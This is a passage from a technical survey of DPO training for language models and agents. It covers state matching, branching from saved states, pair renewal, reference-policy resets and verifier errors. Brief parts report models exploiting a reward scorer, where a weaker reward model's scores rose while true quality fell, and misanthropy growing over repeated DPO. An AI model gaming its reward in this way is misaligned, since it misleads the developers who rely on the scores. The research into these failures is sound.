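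Long trajectories are also hard to use in DPO. Fine-tuning used sequences of up to 128,000 tokens, but DPO, which has to process two trajectories per example, had a limit of 48,000. Longer trajectories must be truncated or left out. Truncating them can remove the final answer, which may be the main difference between the two attempts, while leaving them out favours easier questions. Length clearly matters for this kind of task. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard search questions in Chinese, OffSeeker's accuracy was 3.5% with room for 16,000 tokens and 30.0% with room for 128,000.

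DPO's main advantage over online reinforcement learning is that training is cheaper and faster. In a trial by Zhou and colleagues, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in web searches, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. DPO makes no searches during training, although the agent still has to search to generate the trajectories.

In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) returned to outside references for the chosen side. Their agents answer financial questions by calling data tools. For each question, the researchers collected a reference trajectory from stronger models and an attempt from a fine-tuned Qwen 3 model. They compared the two on a rubric with nine measures and kept the pair only if the reference did better. This avoids training the agent to prefer a worse trajectory, but it also discards cases where the agent did better. Because the chosen side always comes from the reference,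 the agent can also learn to copy the reference's style.

The results depended heavily on the size of the model:

| Measure | 8B, fine-tuned | 8B, after DPO | 32B, fine-tuned | 32B, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of tool selection (F1) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Trajectories without a final answer | 10.2% | 16.3% | 43.9% | 5.8% |
| Quality of final answer (1 to 5) | 2.52 | 2.35 | 1.93 | 2.71 |

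Much of the larger model's gain probably came from learning to finish its trajectories. After fine-tuning, it failed to reach an answer in 43.9% of them, so many of its pairs probably contrasted a finished trajectory with an unfinished one. Its tool selection improved much less. The smaller model already finished about 90% of the time, and DPO led it to make more tool calls (7.0 per question instead of 5.8), which often filled its context before it could answer. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model's weaker tool selection, but the two models also had different failures to learn from.

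### Matching attempts at the same page

Verma builds pairs from single actions by finding two attempts that reached the same web page and then took different actions. A guardrail, a checker that watches the agent, passes or fails every action, so Verma doesn't have to infer an action's quality from the final outcome. Each log entry contains the page's address, a hash of its contents (a short code that changes when the contents change) and the goal. Verma groups the entries that match on all three and pairs each passing action in a group with each failing one.

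In the printer example, both attempts reach a form with the description filled in and no priority set. The prompt is that page and the goal, the chosen action sets the priority to High, and the rejected action sets it to Low. The pair no longer treats B's search and description as rejected. If five attempts had set High and four had set Low, the method would produce 20 copies of this comparison, so duplicates need removing.

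Verma, citing *TGPO* (2025), says that pairing whole trajectories lowers the success rate by about 6.5%. *TGPO* merges trajectories into a tree so that the same action in the same state can't count as good in one attempt and bad in another. It reached 78.6% on a shopping benchmark, compared with 72.1% for ordinary DPO. This result supports assigning credit more finely, but it compares DPO with an entire tree-based method, so it doesn't measure how much Verma's pairs help.

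Many attempts never reach an identical page. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) instead has a language model read one passing and one failing attempt in full and find the decision where each settled on its approach. The paper uses these decisions for test questions, but the same search could supply training pairs. A single attempt can be enough if the agent abandons one approach and succeeds with another. The model must then quote, word for word and in order, the commitment to the first approach, the failure that ended it, the commitment to the second and the evidence that it worked, which makes an invented decision point easier to catch.

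### When two states match

Two states match for the purpose of a pair if every action has the same chance of success from both. States that show identical pages may still not match. Suppose the printer form has an earlier page that asks for the office location, and the website stores the answer without showing it again. One agent gives the location and another skips the question. Their final pages look the same, but submitting succeeds for the first and fails for the second, so "submit" would be both the chosen and the rejected action in a pair. Conflicting verdicts on the same action are a warning that the states don't match or that the verifier is inconsistent.

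Other hidden differences include login permissions, saved drafts, changed files, earlier submissions and what the agent has read. Attempt A might have set High because an earlier page defined printer faults as urgent. If the prompt for the pair contains only the form, training encourages the model to choose High without the information that justified it. Conversely, a clock or changing advertisement on the page can alter the hash and prevent a valid match.

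Researchers in online reinforcement learning have tried several ways to match states:

- GiGPO groups steps by their current observation, and HGPO refines these groups by the history they share, as *TSBPO* (2026) describes.
- *STAPO* (2026) requires exact matches for structured observations but accepts similar ones when the observation is free text.
- *Reason in Chains, Learn in Trees* (2026) treats two steps as equivalent if the policy gives similar probabilities to the possible actions at both.

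The last approach can match pages that look different, but it depends on the policy having learned which details affect the result. If the agent hasn't learned that the office location matters, it will behave the same way with and without the location, and the method will merge the two states.

An alternative is to write rules for which actions can be swapped without changing the resulting state. Two actions that only read data usually can be, but swapping two that write data may change the state. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) relies on human experts for such rules because the rules depend on each tool's side effects and are difficult to automate.

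### Branching from a saved state

A developer who controls the environment can avoid most of the matching problem by saving its state and trying several actions from the same copy. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, did this in simulated systems for tasks such as managing orders and reminders:

1. The fine-tuned agent attempts a task, always writing its most probable next token. The system saves the state before up to ten of its decisions.
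2. At each saved point, the agent samples two alternatives to its original decision at a temperature of 1.
3. The system restores the saved state for each alternative and executes it. The agent then continues to the end, again writing its most probable tokens.
4. A program checks whether the final result meets every requirement of the task.
5. If one decision led to a pass and another to a failure, the two form a pair. Each saved point contributes at most one pair.

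The agent sees the same history in every branch, so the environment and the prompt match. Branching takes at most 21 complete trajectories per task, the original and two for each of ten decisions. Only the turn where the branches differ enters the loss. That turn averages about 70 tokens and follows a context of about 3,340 tokens. The rest of each branch serves only to label it.

If attempt B were the original trajectory, the method might produce these results:

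| Saved before | B's action | Sampled alternative | Result of the alternative | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Use the search | Use the menu | Fails, because the agent still sets Low | None |
| Step 3 | Set Low | Set High | Passes | Set High over Set Low |
| Step 4 | Submit | Change Low to High | Passes | Change Low to High over Submit |

The pair from step 4 trains the agent to repair a mistake. Verma's method could find this pair only if another attempt had reached the same form with Low already selected and then corrected the selection.

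Training on the 1,150 pairs from this procedure raised a 30-billion-parameter model's scores on three tests of tool use: from 85.1 to 88.2 on τ²-bench, from 60.6 to 62.8 on BFCL v4 multi-turn and from 52.8 to 56.2 on MCP-Atlas. Fine-tuning on about 30,000 successful trajectories had already added between 30 and 36 points on each. The MCP-Atlas gain is only three of 89 tasks. These are still good gains for so few pairs, but Yuan and colleagues didn't train on whole-trajectory pairs from the same tasks for comparison, so the benefit of isolating the decision is unknown.

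*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to failed trajectories, building DPO pairs only at steps where a different action turns failure into success. *Adversarial Speculative Reasoning Improves Long Horizon Agents* (2026) narrows the loss further when the decision is a sentence inside a longer passage of reasoning. The loss has full weight from 32 tokens before that sentence to the sentence's end, then fades to zero over the next 128 tokens.

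Saving and restoring is rarely possible on a live website, where an agent can't take back an email or an order. Even in a simulation, running every branch to the end can take many steps. *EVOKE* (2026) instead executes only the candidate actions from the same state, plus a short follow-up if the effect isn't clear. A language model then labels the actions that advanced the goal, and actions with too little evidence get no label. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) has a language model predict how each branch would continue, without executing it, and judge whether it would succeed. It then drops pairs with low confidence. This works without a simulator, but a model that has no information about the hidden office location can't predict its effect.

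### How later steps mislabel an action

Even with matched states, the final outcome can give the wrong label. An agent might set the priority correctly and then fail because it closes the form without submitting. Another might set it to Low, notice the mistake and correct it. If these were the two branches from step 3, setting the priority to Low would become the chosen action.

Let $p_1$ be the chance of success after the better action and $p_2$ the chance after the worse one. With one independent continuation for each, a pair arises only when the outcomes differ, and the share of such pairs in the wrong order is

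$$\frac{p_2(1-p_1)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}$$

For success rates of 60% and 40%, about 31% of the pairs are in the wrong order. The problem is worse for early decisions because more can go wrong afterwards. Suppose every later step has a 5% chance of ruining the attempt, and the worse action cuts the chance of success by a fifth. Then about 22% of the pairs are in the wrong order with two steps left, and about 40% with 14 steps left.

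Actions that make no difference can also produce pairs. If three equally good candidates each have an independent 50% chance of success, there is a 75% chance that at least one passes and at least one fails. In the printer example, opening the form from the menu could be preferred to searching for it just because the agent happened to choose High later in that branch.

Yuan and colleagues reduce this noise by having the agent always choose its most probable token after the branch. Repeating a branch then gives the same result if the environment is deterministic. But a small difference in wording at the branch can still change the agent's path, and the label reflects only the path it took. Sampling several continuations would give a better estimate but would require running the environment for each one. A direct check on the action, like Verma's guardrail, avoids the noise from later steps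 but depends on the checker judging that action correctly.

### Useful actions in failed attempts

An agent can do most of a task correctly and still fail. Lan and colleagues looked for useful actions in the failed trajectories of GPT-4, which solved only about 36% of their WebShop training tasks. When none of the listed products fitted the request, their smaller agent tended to pick one anyway, while GPT-4 often went to the next page of results, even in attempts that later failed for another reason.

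To find such actions, they restarted the smaller agent from five evenly spaced points in each GPT-4 trajectory. If the agent failed from the beginning but succeeded from a later point, they treated GPT-4's actions up to that point as helpful. If it succeeded from one point and failed from the next, they assumed something harmful had happened in between. They then looked for a successful continuation from the second point, which would show how to recover.

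In attempt B, a restart after step 2 might succeed while one after step 3 fails. The agent could then safely learn from the search and the description, but not from setting Low. If a later trajectory started from the state after step 3, changed Low to High and passed, the agent would learn that correction without learning to set Low first.

Lan and colleagues used the selected actions for fine-tuning, not DPO. With six simulated attempts per task in each round, their method succeeded on 58.4% of WebShop tasks and 68.5% of ScienceWorld tasks. Fine-tuning on successful trajectories alone, also with six attempts, reached 53.6% and 62.5%. Adding trajectories from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 11 attempts per task, raised the WebShop figure to 62.0%.

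They suggest preference learning with the helpful actions as chosen outputs. In WebShop, for example, the prompt could be a list of results, with opening the next page as the chosen output and picking an unsuitable product as the rejected one. Finding rejected actions this way requires more care, because each restart gives only one noisy result. If the agent had an independent 50% chance of success from the beginning and from each of the five later points, about 89% of trajectories would contain a success followed by a failure by chance. Mistaking such a failure for the effect of a harmful action does little damage in fine-tuning, since the agent still trains on actions that led to success. In DPO, the supposedly harmful actions would become rejected outputs, so a developer should repeat the restarts from both before and after an action before training the agent to avoid it.

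## Renewing the pairs from round to round

Preference pairs contain the mistakes a model made when it generated them. Training changes which mistakes the model makes, so the pairs become outdated.

Suppose a model answers the question about Natalia's clips with 24 in 30% of its attempts and with 144 in 10%. In most of the resulting pairs, the rejected output ends in 24. After some training, the model gives 24 in only 1% of attempts but still gives 144 in 10%. Training on most of the pairs now lowers the probability of a mistake that the model has almost stopped making. The chosen outputs also become outdated, because the model may now write better solutions than those in the data.

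New pairs fix this but require another round of generation and checking. The developer has to decide how often to make them, whether to reset the reference policy at the same time, what to keep from earlier rounds, and when to stop.

### How often to regenerate

Lanchantin and colleagues compared renewal intervals for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on over 250,000 maths problems. For each problem, their software paired a random pass with a random failure. Roughly half of each batch yielded no pair. The generating model received the latest weights after every update, every 10 updates, every 100 updates, or never. These are the accuracies, with standard errors:

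| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% ± 1.6 | 33.9% ± 0.6 | 23.7% ± 5.2 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 53.7% ± 1.6 | 36.4% ± 0.6 | 28.8% ± 7.0 |
| DPO, renewal every 100 updates | 58.9% ± 1.2 | 39.3% ± 0.4 | 35.1% ± 5.3 |
| DPO, renewal every 10 updates | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 39.4% ± 0.5 | 31.4% ± 4.3 |
| DPO, renewal at every update | 58.7% ± 1.2 | 39.6% ± 0.5 | 32.9% ± 5.2 |
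| GRPO | 58.1% ± 1.3 | 38.8% ± 0.5 | 33.6% ± 5.1 |

Renewing the pairs every 100 updates gained 5.2 points over fixed pairs on MATH500. Renewing them more often made no clear difference. The standard errors come from sampling 50 answers per problem, so they don't include variation between training runs.

The 5.2 points may not all come from fresh pairs, because the fixed-pair run also kept its original reference policy, while the other DPO runs reset theirs at each renewal. In a second experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the original reference policy in every DPO run. They trained the same model on open-ended instructions, with a reward model ranking the outputs. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 53.2% with fixed pairs, 81.6% with renewal every 10 updates and 83.1% with renewal at every update, so fresh pairs helped a great deal even without resetting the reference policy.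 GRPO reached 75.2%.

Renewing the pairs every 100 updates was too unstable in that experiment. It had only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates went through all of them about three times. In the maths experiment, the same interval covered a small fraction of the problems. It therefore makes sense to judge an interval by both the number of updates and how often the model sees each pair.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that DPO with renewed pairs consistently beat DPO with fixed pairs. Other work from 2026 tests old samples in online reinforcement learning, with mixed results:

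- In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for GRPO and two related methods as the number of updates per batch of samples rose from 4 to 16.
- In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO reached 39.0% on five benchmarks when the generating model received new weights every 128 updates. A method designed for old samples reached 46.4% on the same schedule, about the same as it did with new weights every eight updates.
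- *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO that generates samples only four times in 4,096 updates.

GRPO can therefore also work with infrequent renewal, but it needs changes to do so. In the maths experiment, DPO tolerated a renewal interval of 100 updates without modification.

### Why online DPO and GRPO scored alike

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that when rewards are pass or fail and GRPO doesn't clip its updates, the DPO and GRPO gradients combine the same terms and differ only in the positive weights on them. Each term raises the log-probability of a pass and lowers that of a failure.

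For a prompt with solve rate $p$ and a perfect verifier, let $g_w$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over correct outputs, and $g_l$ the average over wrong ones. The probabilities of all outputs sum to one, so $p\,g_w + (1-p)\,g_l = 0$. The gradient of the solve rate is $\nabla p = p\,g_w$. Together these give

$$g_w - g_l = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)} = \nabla\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the developer renews the pairs and resets the reference policy at every update, each pair has a weight of 0.5. The average DPO update on a prompt that yields a pair then points in the direction that raises the log-odds of success.

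*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that GRPO gives each pass a weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure a weight of $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the solve rate. At a solve rate of 5%, these are about 4.4 and 0.23, so rare passes get large weights. For a group of $N$ outputs with $k$ passes, the update is the difference between the average pass and the average failure, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(N-k)}/N$.

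The two methods therefore weight prompts similarly. With eight samples each, a prompt with a 5% solve rate gets, under online DPO, on average about 34% as much weight as one with a 50% solve rate. Under GRPO it gets about 25% as much, or about 19% in the version that Lanchantin and colleagues describe, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

DPO normally uses only one pass and one failure from each group of samples. Lanchantin and colleagues also tested GroupDPO, which averages the loss over every combination of a pass and a failure. With $k$ passes among $N$ outputs, and $\ell_{ij}$ for the DPO loss on pass $i$ and failure $j$, the GroupDPO loss is

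$$\frac{1}{k(N-k)}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{N-k}\ell_{ij}$$

It performed about the same as a single random pair, as did a mixture of GroupDPO and GRPO. With equal weights, a random pair gives the same average update as the full set of combinations, but with more noise.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that adding a likelihood term for the chosen output didn't help either, although it had raised the first-round score of Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization by 11 points. They explain that the chosen outputs lost little probability in their runs, so the term had little to correct. Renewing the pairs often may be part of the reason, since training then spends less time on each pair.

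Their DPO runs often diverged suddenly, and the most useful remedy was a larger epsilon in the Adam optimiser. Epsilon is a small constant added to Adam's estimate of the gradient's usual size, and Adam divides each update by the sum. If epsilon is tiny, Adam can take full-sized steps even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. They used $10^{-4}$ for maths and $10^{-8}$ for open-ended instructions. A larger epsilon slows learning, but a higher learning rate or a looser limit on gradient size can make up for it. They also advise against dividing the GRPO loss or the likelihood term by output length, because this can bias training towards short answers.

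### Whether to reset the reference policy

Keeping the reference policy fixed across rounds changes the gradient weight of a new pair. Suppose that by the third round, a newly sampled pass has a log-ratio of +30 against the original model and a new failure has a log-ratio of +10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is already 2 before the model trains on this pair, so its weight is 0.12. Resetting the reference policy to the current model returns the weight to 0.5. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives this loss of gradient as a reason to update the reference policy between stages.

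In the maths experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO with a fixed reference policy could make responses collapse to very short lengths, and the validation reward fell as they shortened. Faster training increased the risk. At the start, the model's short responses were more often correct than its long ones, and its response lengths formed two clusters, one very short and one very long. The researchers suspect that this made it easy for training to push the model towards ever shorter answers. When the reference policy was reset regularly, response length grew gradually instead.

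Several other experiments favour resets:

- In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues report that a method called M-DPO did better with a moving reference policy than with a fixed one.
- *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) supports two ways of moving it. A hard update copies the current model every $\tau$ steps. A soft update moves the reference policy's parameters a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the current model's at every step.
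- Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with a relative of DPO, and it improved in every round. Each round reset the reference policy and used new outputs. After the third, the version that sampled throughout training won 93.8% of comparisons with the starting model. The same reward model labelled the data and judged the comparisons, so this measures success at pleasing that scorer.

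Resetting the reference model also lets the policy move further than one round allows. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses identity preference optimisation, whose exact solution multiplies an output's reference probability by $e^{w/\beta}$ and rescales, where $w$ is the output's chance of beating a random sampled output. With a pass-fail verifier and coin flips for ties, $w$ is always 0.5 higher for a pass than for a failure, so one round multiplies the odds of a pass by $e^{1/(2\beta)}$.

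With $\beta = 1$ and a starting pass rate of 20%, the solution with a fixed reference policy has a pass rate of 29%, regardless of the number of rounds. Resetting the reference policy each round would raise this to 75% after five rounds. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the solution reaches 97% in a single round, so the limit seldom matters at common settings. Mroueh derives a similar limit for GRPO, where the final pass rate depends on $\beta$ and the reference policy's pass rate.

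*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives another argument, based on a theoretical result about online reinforcement learning. In a case the paper constructs, the starting model needs at most six samples on average to produce an optimal output. When a simple method trains this model, the average reward rises steadily, but the optimal output becomes extremely improbable, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A strong penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the model, replaced at intervals, prevents this. A penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't, because it must be weak if the model is to improve much.

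The proof covers versions of GRPO and some methods with a squared loss, but not DPO. The failure also requires outputs with middling rewards that can gain probability as correct outputs lose it. With pass-fail rewards on a single prompt, the average reward is the solve rate, so it can't rise while correct outputs become rarer. A developer who ranks programs by the share of tests passed has more reason to worry, because partly correct programs get middling rewards.

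Resetting the reference policy to the latest model removes the tie to the original model's behaviour. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) explains that errors from noisy preferences in one round enter the next reference policy and can grow over several rounds. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), traits such as misanthropy grew stronger over repeated DPO when each cycle continued from the previous model and used it as the reference policy, but not when each cycle restarted from the original model. Restarting from the original model and training on the latest pairs is therefore a cautious alternative, although the model must relearn everything each time and the pairs are off-policy from the first update.

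Chen and colleagues prove that preference training on a model's own outputs can also become unstable. If the preferences are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), aggressive updates can make the policy oscillate forever. A judge that compares outputs in pairs can produce such circular preferences, unlike a pass-fail verifier. If the preferences are consistent, the policy may instead concentrate on a few outputs. Gentler updates, a partial reset of the reference policy or some off-policy samples can restore stability.

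For maths with a reliable verifier, the evidence supports resetting the reference policy with each new set of pairs. If the verifier may be unreliable, a fixed reference policy or a restart limits the damage from its errors.

### What to keep from earlier rounds

Old pairs take little compute to reuse because the developer has already generated and verified them. Qian and colleagues keep theirs in a buffer of limited size, adding new pairs each round and removing the oldest or least useful. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of online DPO in which each update refits the policy to every comparison collected so far. That analysis assumes exact optimisation, but a developer with limited training time has to divide updates between old mistakes and new ones.

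Research on models trained repeatedly on generated data gives another reason to keep some pairs from earlier rounds. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that model collapse, a gradual loss of variety, occurs when synthetic data replaces real data, while accumulating both keeps the error bounded. Stored pairs from a single model contain no human-written data, so this protection may not fully apply to them.

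Passes on hard prompts are the most valuable part of the old data, since one may have taken dozens of samples to find. A reasonable compromise is to keep these passes and pair them with fresh failures, so that the rejected responses are mistakes the model currently makes. If the verifier has improved since, it should recheck the old passes.

Prompts also become less useful over time, because those the model nearly always solves seldom yield a pair. The developer can retire these prompts, sample from harder ones instead, and later retest a few of the retired prompts to check for forgetting. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found another problem with reuse in online reinforcement learning, linking the loss of varied solutions to too many passes over the data and too much training on individual problems.

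With enough prompts, each round can use different ones. Jiao and colleagues split about 790,000 maths problems into parts and used around 160,000 per round. On a task with less data, they mixed new prompts with the old ones in each round.

### Six rounds compared with online reinforcement learning

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, tested how much repeated rounds of DPO can improve a model on modest hardware. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on about 8,000 of the harder questions in MATH. In each round, the current model answered the questions, an answer check separated passes from failures, and DPO trained the model on the resulting pairs with $\beta = 0.1$.

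More elaborate filtering made little difference in an earlier test with a single round. Pairs built from answer checks raised the general Qwen2.5-7B model's average score on four maths benchmarks from 56.7% to 63.0%. Pairs ranked by learned reward models gave averages between 62.2% and 64.0%. The best version also used wrong answers with high reward scores as rejected outputs, to keep the model from learning to exploit the scorer.

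The starting model mattered more. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model rose only from 25.4% to 25.7% with the same answer-checked recipe. Lanchantin and colleagues got much larger gains from a Llama of the same size, but they started with the instruction-tuned version, whose initial MATH500 score was more than twice as high, and used far more training problems.

This table compares the six-round DPO model with models that other groups trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B using pass-fail rewards. SimpleRL-Zero, SimpleRL-Zoo and PURE-VR used other forms of online reinforcement learning:

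| Model | MATH500 | Minerva | Olympiad | AMC23 | AIME24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.8 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 37.5 | 16.7 | 32.0 |
| Six rounds of DPO | 74.8 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 67.5 | 26.7 | 48.2 |
| GRPO | 76.2 | 32.7 | 38.1 | 55.0 | 16.7 | 43.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 78.0 | 33.1 | 36.6 | 60.0 | 26.7 | 46.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 80.4 | 39.7 | 38.8 | 57.5 | 26.7 | 48.7 |
| PURE-VR | 79.8 | 36.8 | 41.9 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 47.7 |

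The averages are close, but DPO's depends heavily on AMC23, which has only 40 questions. Without AMC23, DPO averages 43.4, ahead of GRPO at 40.9 but behind SimpleRL-Zero at 43.6, PURE-VR at 44.6 and SimpleRL-Zoo at 46.4. Every reinforcement learning model beat DPO on MATH500, which had the largest margin of the benchmarks with hundreds of questions. Online reinforcement learning therefore probably kept a small advantage.

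DPO used much less compute. Each round took two to two and a half hours of sampling and one hour of training on four A800 GPUs, and all the rounds together took about a day. SimpleRL-Zero used 32 H100s for a day and a half, and PURE-VR used eight A100s for a day.

Tu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature as the rounds went on, from 0.7 to 1.0 in round four and 1.2 in round six. The average score shows why:

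| Temperature | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.7 | 44.5 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 45.5 |
| Rising | 44.5 | 44.7 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 47.6 |

Progress had almost stopped after three rounds, and more varied samples seem to have restarted it. The size of the lead in round six is uncertain, though, because two points equals about three questions on AIME24.

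### How rounds narrow what the model produces

Much of DPO's gain comes from making a model more consistent on problems it could already solve some of the time. In the single-round test by Tu and colleagues, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's most probable answer on MATH500 rose from 64.2% to 74.2%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts barely changed, from 87.8% to 87.6%.

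A separate three-round run, in which a reward model ranked the pairs, showed the same pattern. After successive rounds, single-answer accuracy on MATH500 was 71.8%, 73.0% and 75.0%, while the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers was 81.4%, 80.6% and 81.0%. The later rounds brought single-answer accuracy closer to majority-vote accuracy, which did not improve.

Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, measured consistency directly. Their agents answer questions by writing logical constraints and running them through Z3, a program that checks whether the constraints can all hold at once. They fine-tuned each agent on a teacher model's successful trajectories, then ran one stage of DPO that preferred those trajectories to failed or poorly supported ones. For the 4-billion-parameter agent, with four attempts at each of 7,254 problems, the results were:

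| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once | Solved all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

The agent trained with DPO solved 25 problems that the fine-tuned agent never solved, but failed to solve eight that the fine-tuned agent had. The set of solved problems had almost no room to grow here, but it also barely grew on five harder benchmarks. On those, DPO raised the share of problems solved in all four attempts from 40.9% to 43.9%, and the share solved at least once from 71.5% to 71.8%.

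More fine-tuning with the same amount of compute also improved consistency. The share solved in all four attempts reached 44.0%, though the share solved at least once fell to 70.0%. Ganguly and colleagues ran only one DPO stage, on another model's outputs, so their results don't measure what happens over many rounds.

Some methods narrow the range of problems a model can solve. *One Symptom, Three Levers* cites an experiment in which a model learned from its own outputs without DPO. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

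*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO's optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. In theory, DPO should therefore preserve the balance between rare and common correct methods, but it doesn't restore variety that a model has already lost.

In practice, training takes small steps from a limited number of samples, which puts rare methods at a disadvantage. A method that the model uses in 2% of its attempts is missing from a set of eight samples 85% of the time. Even when it appears, it is less likely to be the chosen output than a common one. In a simple model, each output has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Each new pair raises the chosen output's score by a fixed step and lowers the rejected output's score by the same step.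 If one correct method supplies nine out of ten passes and another supplies the rest, the first method's score rises nine times as fast. Once the two scores have risen by 0.9 and 0.1, the first method is about 20 times as common as the second, up from nine times.

Pairs lose weight as their margin grows, which slows this widening. Resetting the reference policy restores their full weight, so frequent resets may speed up the loss of rare methods. Such a loss wouldn't contradict the theory of Huang and colleagues, because their measure counts any optimal output, so a model that always uses one correct method scores perfectly.

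Lanchantin and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell substantially in the maths runs that sampled from an updated model, with both DPO and GRPO, even where response length was stable. They didn't detect a fall with fixed pairs, but they measured entropy on outputs from the original model, so they could have missed one. Adding a reward for entropy to the loss didn't reliably keep entropy stable.

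Entropy measures variety only roughly, because a model can vary its wording while always using the same method. *One Symptom, Three Levers* recommends measuring success over several attempts instead. Some diversity may also be lost before preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two models with the same training stages and found that supervised fine-tuning alone had removed 38% of the base model's diversity in one and 62% in the other.

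### When verifier errors build up

A fixed verifier makes the same mistake about the same output every time, so each round can reinforce that mistake. On the hard prompt from the section on verifier errors, only about 27% of the passes were correct. If several rounds raise the pass rate to 90% but the same share of passes is correct, the model will solve the problem in only about 24% of its attempts.

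Sun and colleagues observed this kind of failure with a learned reward model. They labelled preference data with a strong reward model, trained a second reward model on those labels, and used each one for online training. The 70-billion-parameter model won 85.5% of comparisons against its starting version when trained with the strong reward model, but 52.2%, barely better than chance, when trained with the second. Rewards from the second reward model kept rising during training while those from the strong one fell.

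More rounds can't correct such errors, because each set of pairs comes from the same faulty scores. A developer can use a stricter verifier in later rounds or add checks for the outputs that have become common.

### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when accuracy on held-out problems no longer improves by more than the sampling error. A single bad round isn't enough reason to stop. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, the average score fell by 0.6 points in round seven, which is about how much one AIME24 question changes the average. It is also better to choose the final round on one set of problems and report its accuracy on another, because the best of several noisy scores is usually higher than the true accuracy.

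Another reason to stop is that too few prompts produce both passing and failing responses, but the developer can first try more difficult prompts, more samples per prompt or a higher temperature. If the pass rate keeps rising while an independent check shows no improvement, further rounds with the same verifier are likely to harm the model.

### When pairs are a sensible choice

Pairs are most useful when generation or checking is slow, because between renewals a developer can generate all the outputs in parallel, on separate machines, without delaying training. This suits agents, whose attempts may take many minutes each. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that DPO also needs less memory per training step, since it processes two outputs per prompt while GRPO processes a whole group. Pairs are also a good choice when a developer already has logs of passes and failures, because DPO doesn't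 need to know how probable the outputs were when a model generated them.

If the verifier is fast and reliable and there is enough hardware to sample continuously, online training is the stronger option. Sun and colleagues recommend it when a strong scorer is available, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that DPO lacks exploration and the potential to keep improving in long training runs. Online training can still use DPO instead of GRPO, since DPO did just as well in the maths experiment when its pairs were fresh. A developer who wants pairs for convenience can start by renewing them about every 100 updates, provided that the prompts don't repeat within that interval.

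## Length, style and source as unintended signals in the pairs

Even when the verifier judges every output correctly, chosen and rejected outputs usually differ in more than correctness. The DPO loss falls when the model learns any difference that separates them, including surface features such as length or formatting, which shouldn't decide which output is better.

DPO can exaggerate a small stylistic difference between chosen and rejected responses far beyond anything in the examples, as Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on pairs whose chosen responses had three bold section headings and whose rejected responses had two. The model went from writing 5.9 headings per response to 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered the number to 4.4, since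 it taught the model to imitate responses with three. DPO lowered it to 1.1 when the pairs were reversed, and hardly changed it, at 6.1, when both responses had three headings.

### How well a feature predicts the label

Suppose you had to guess which output in a pair is the chosen one, knowing only which outputs contain a bulleted list. If lists are more common among chosen outputs, you pick the output with a list, and toss a coin when both or neither have one. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that if a share $a$ of the chosen outputs and a share $b$ of the rejected outputs have the feature, the best such guess is right with probability

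$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

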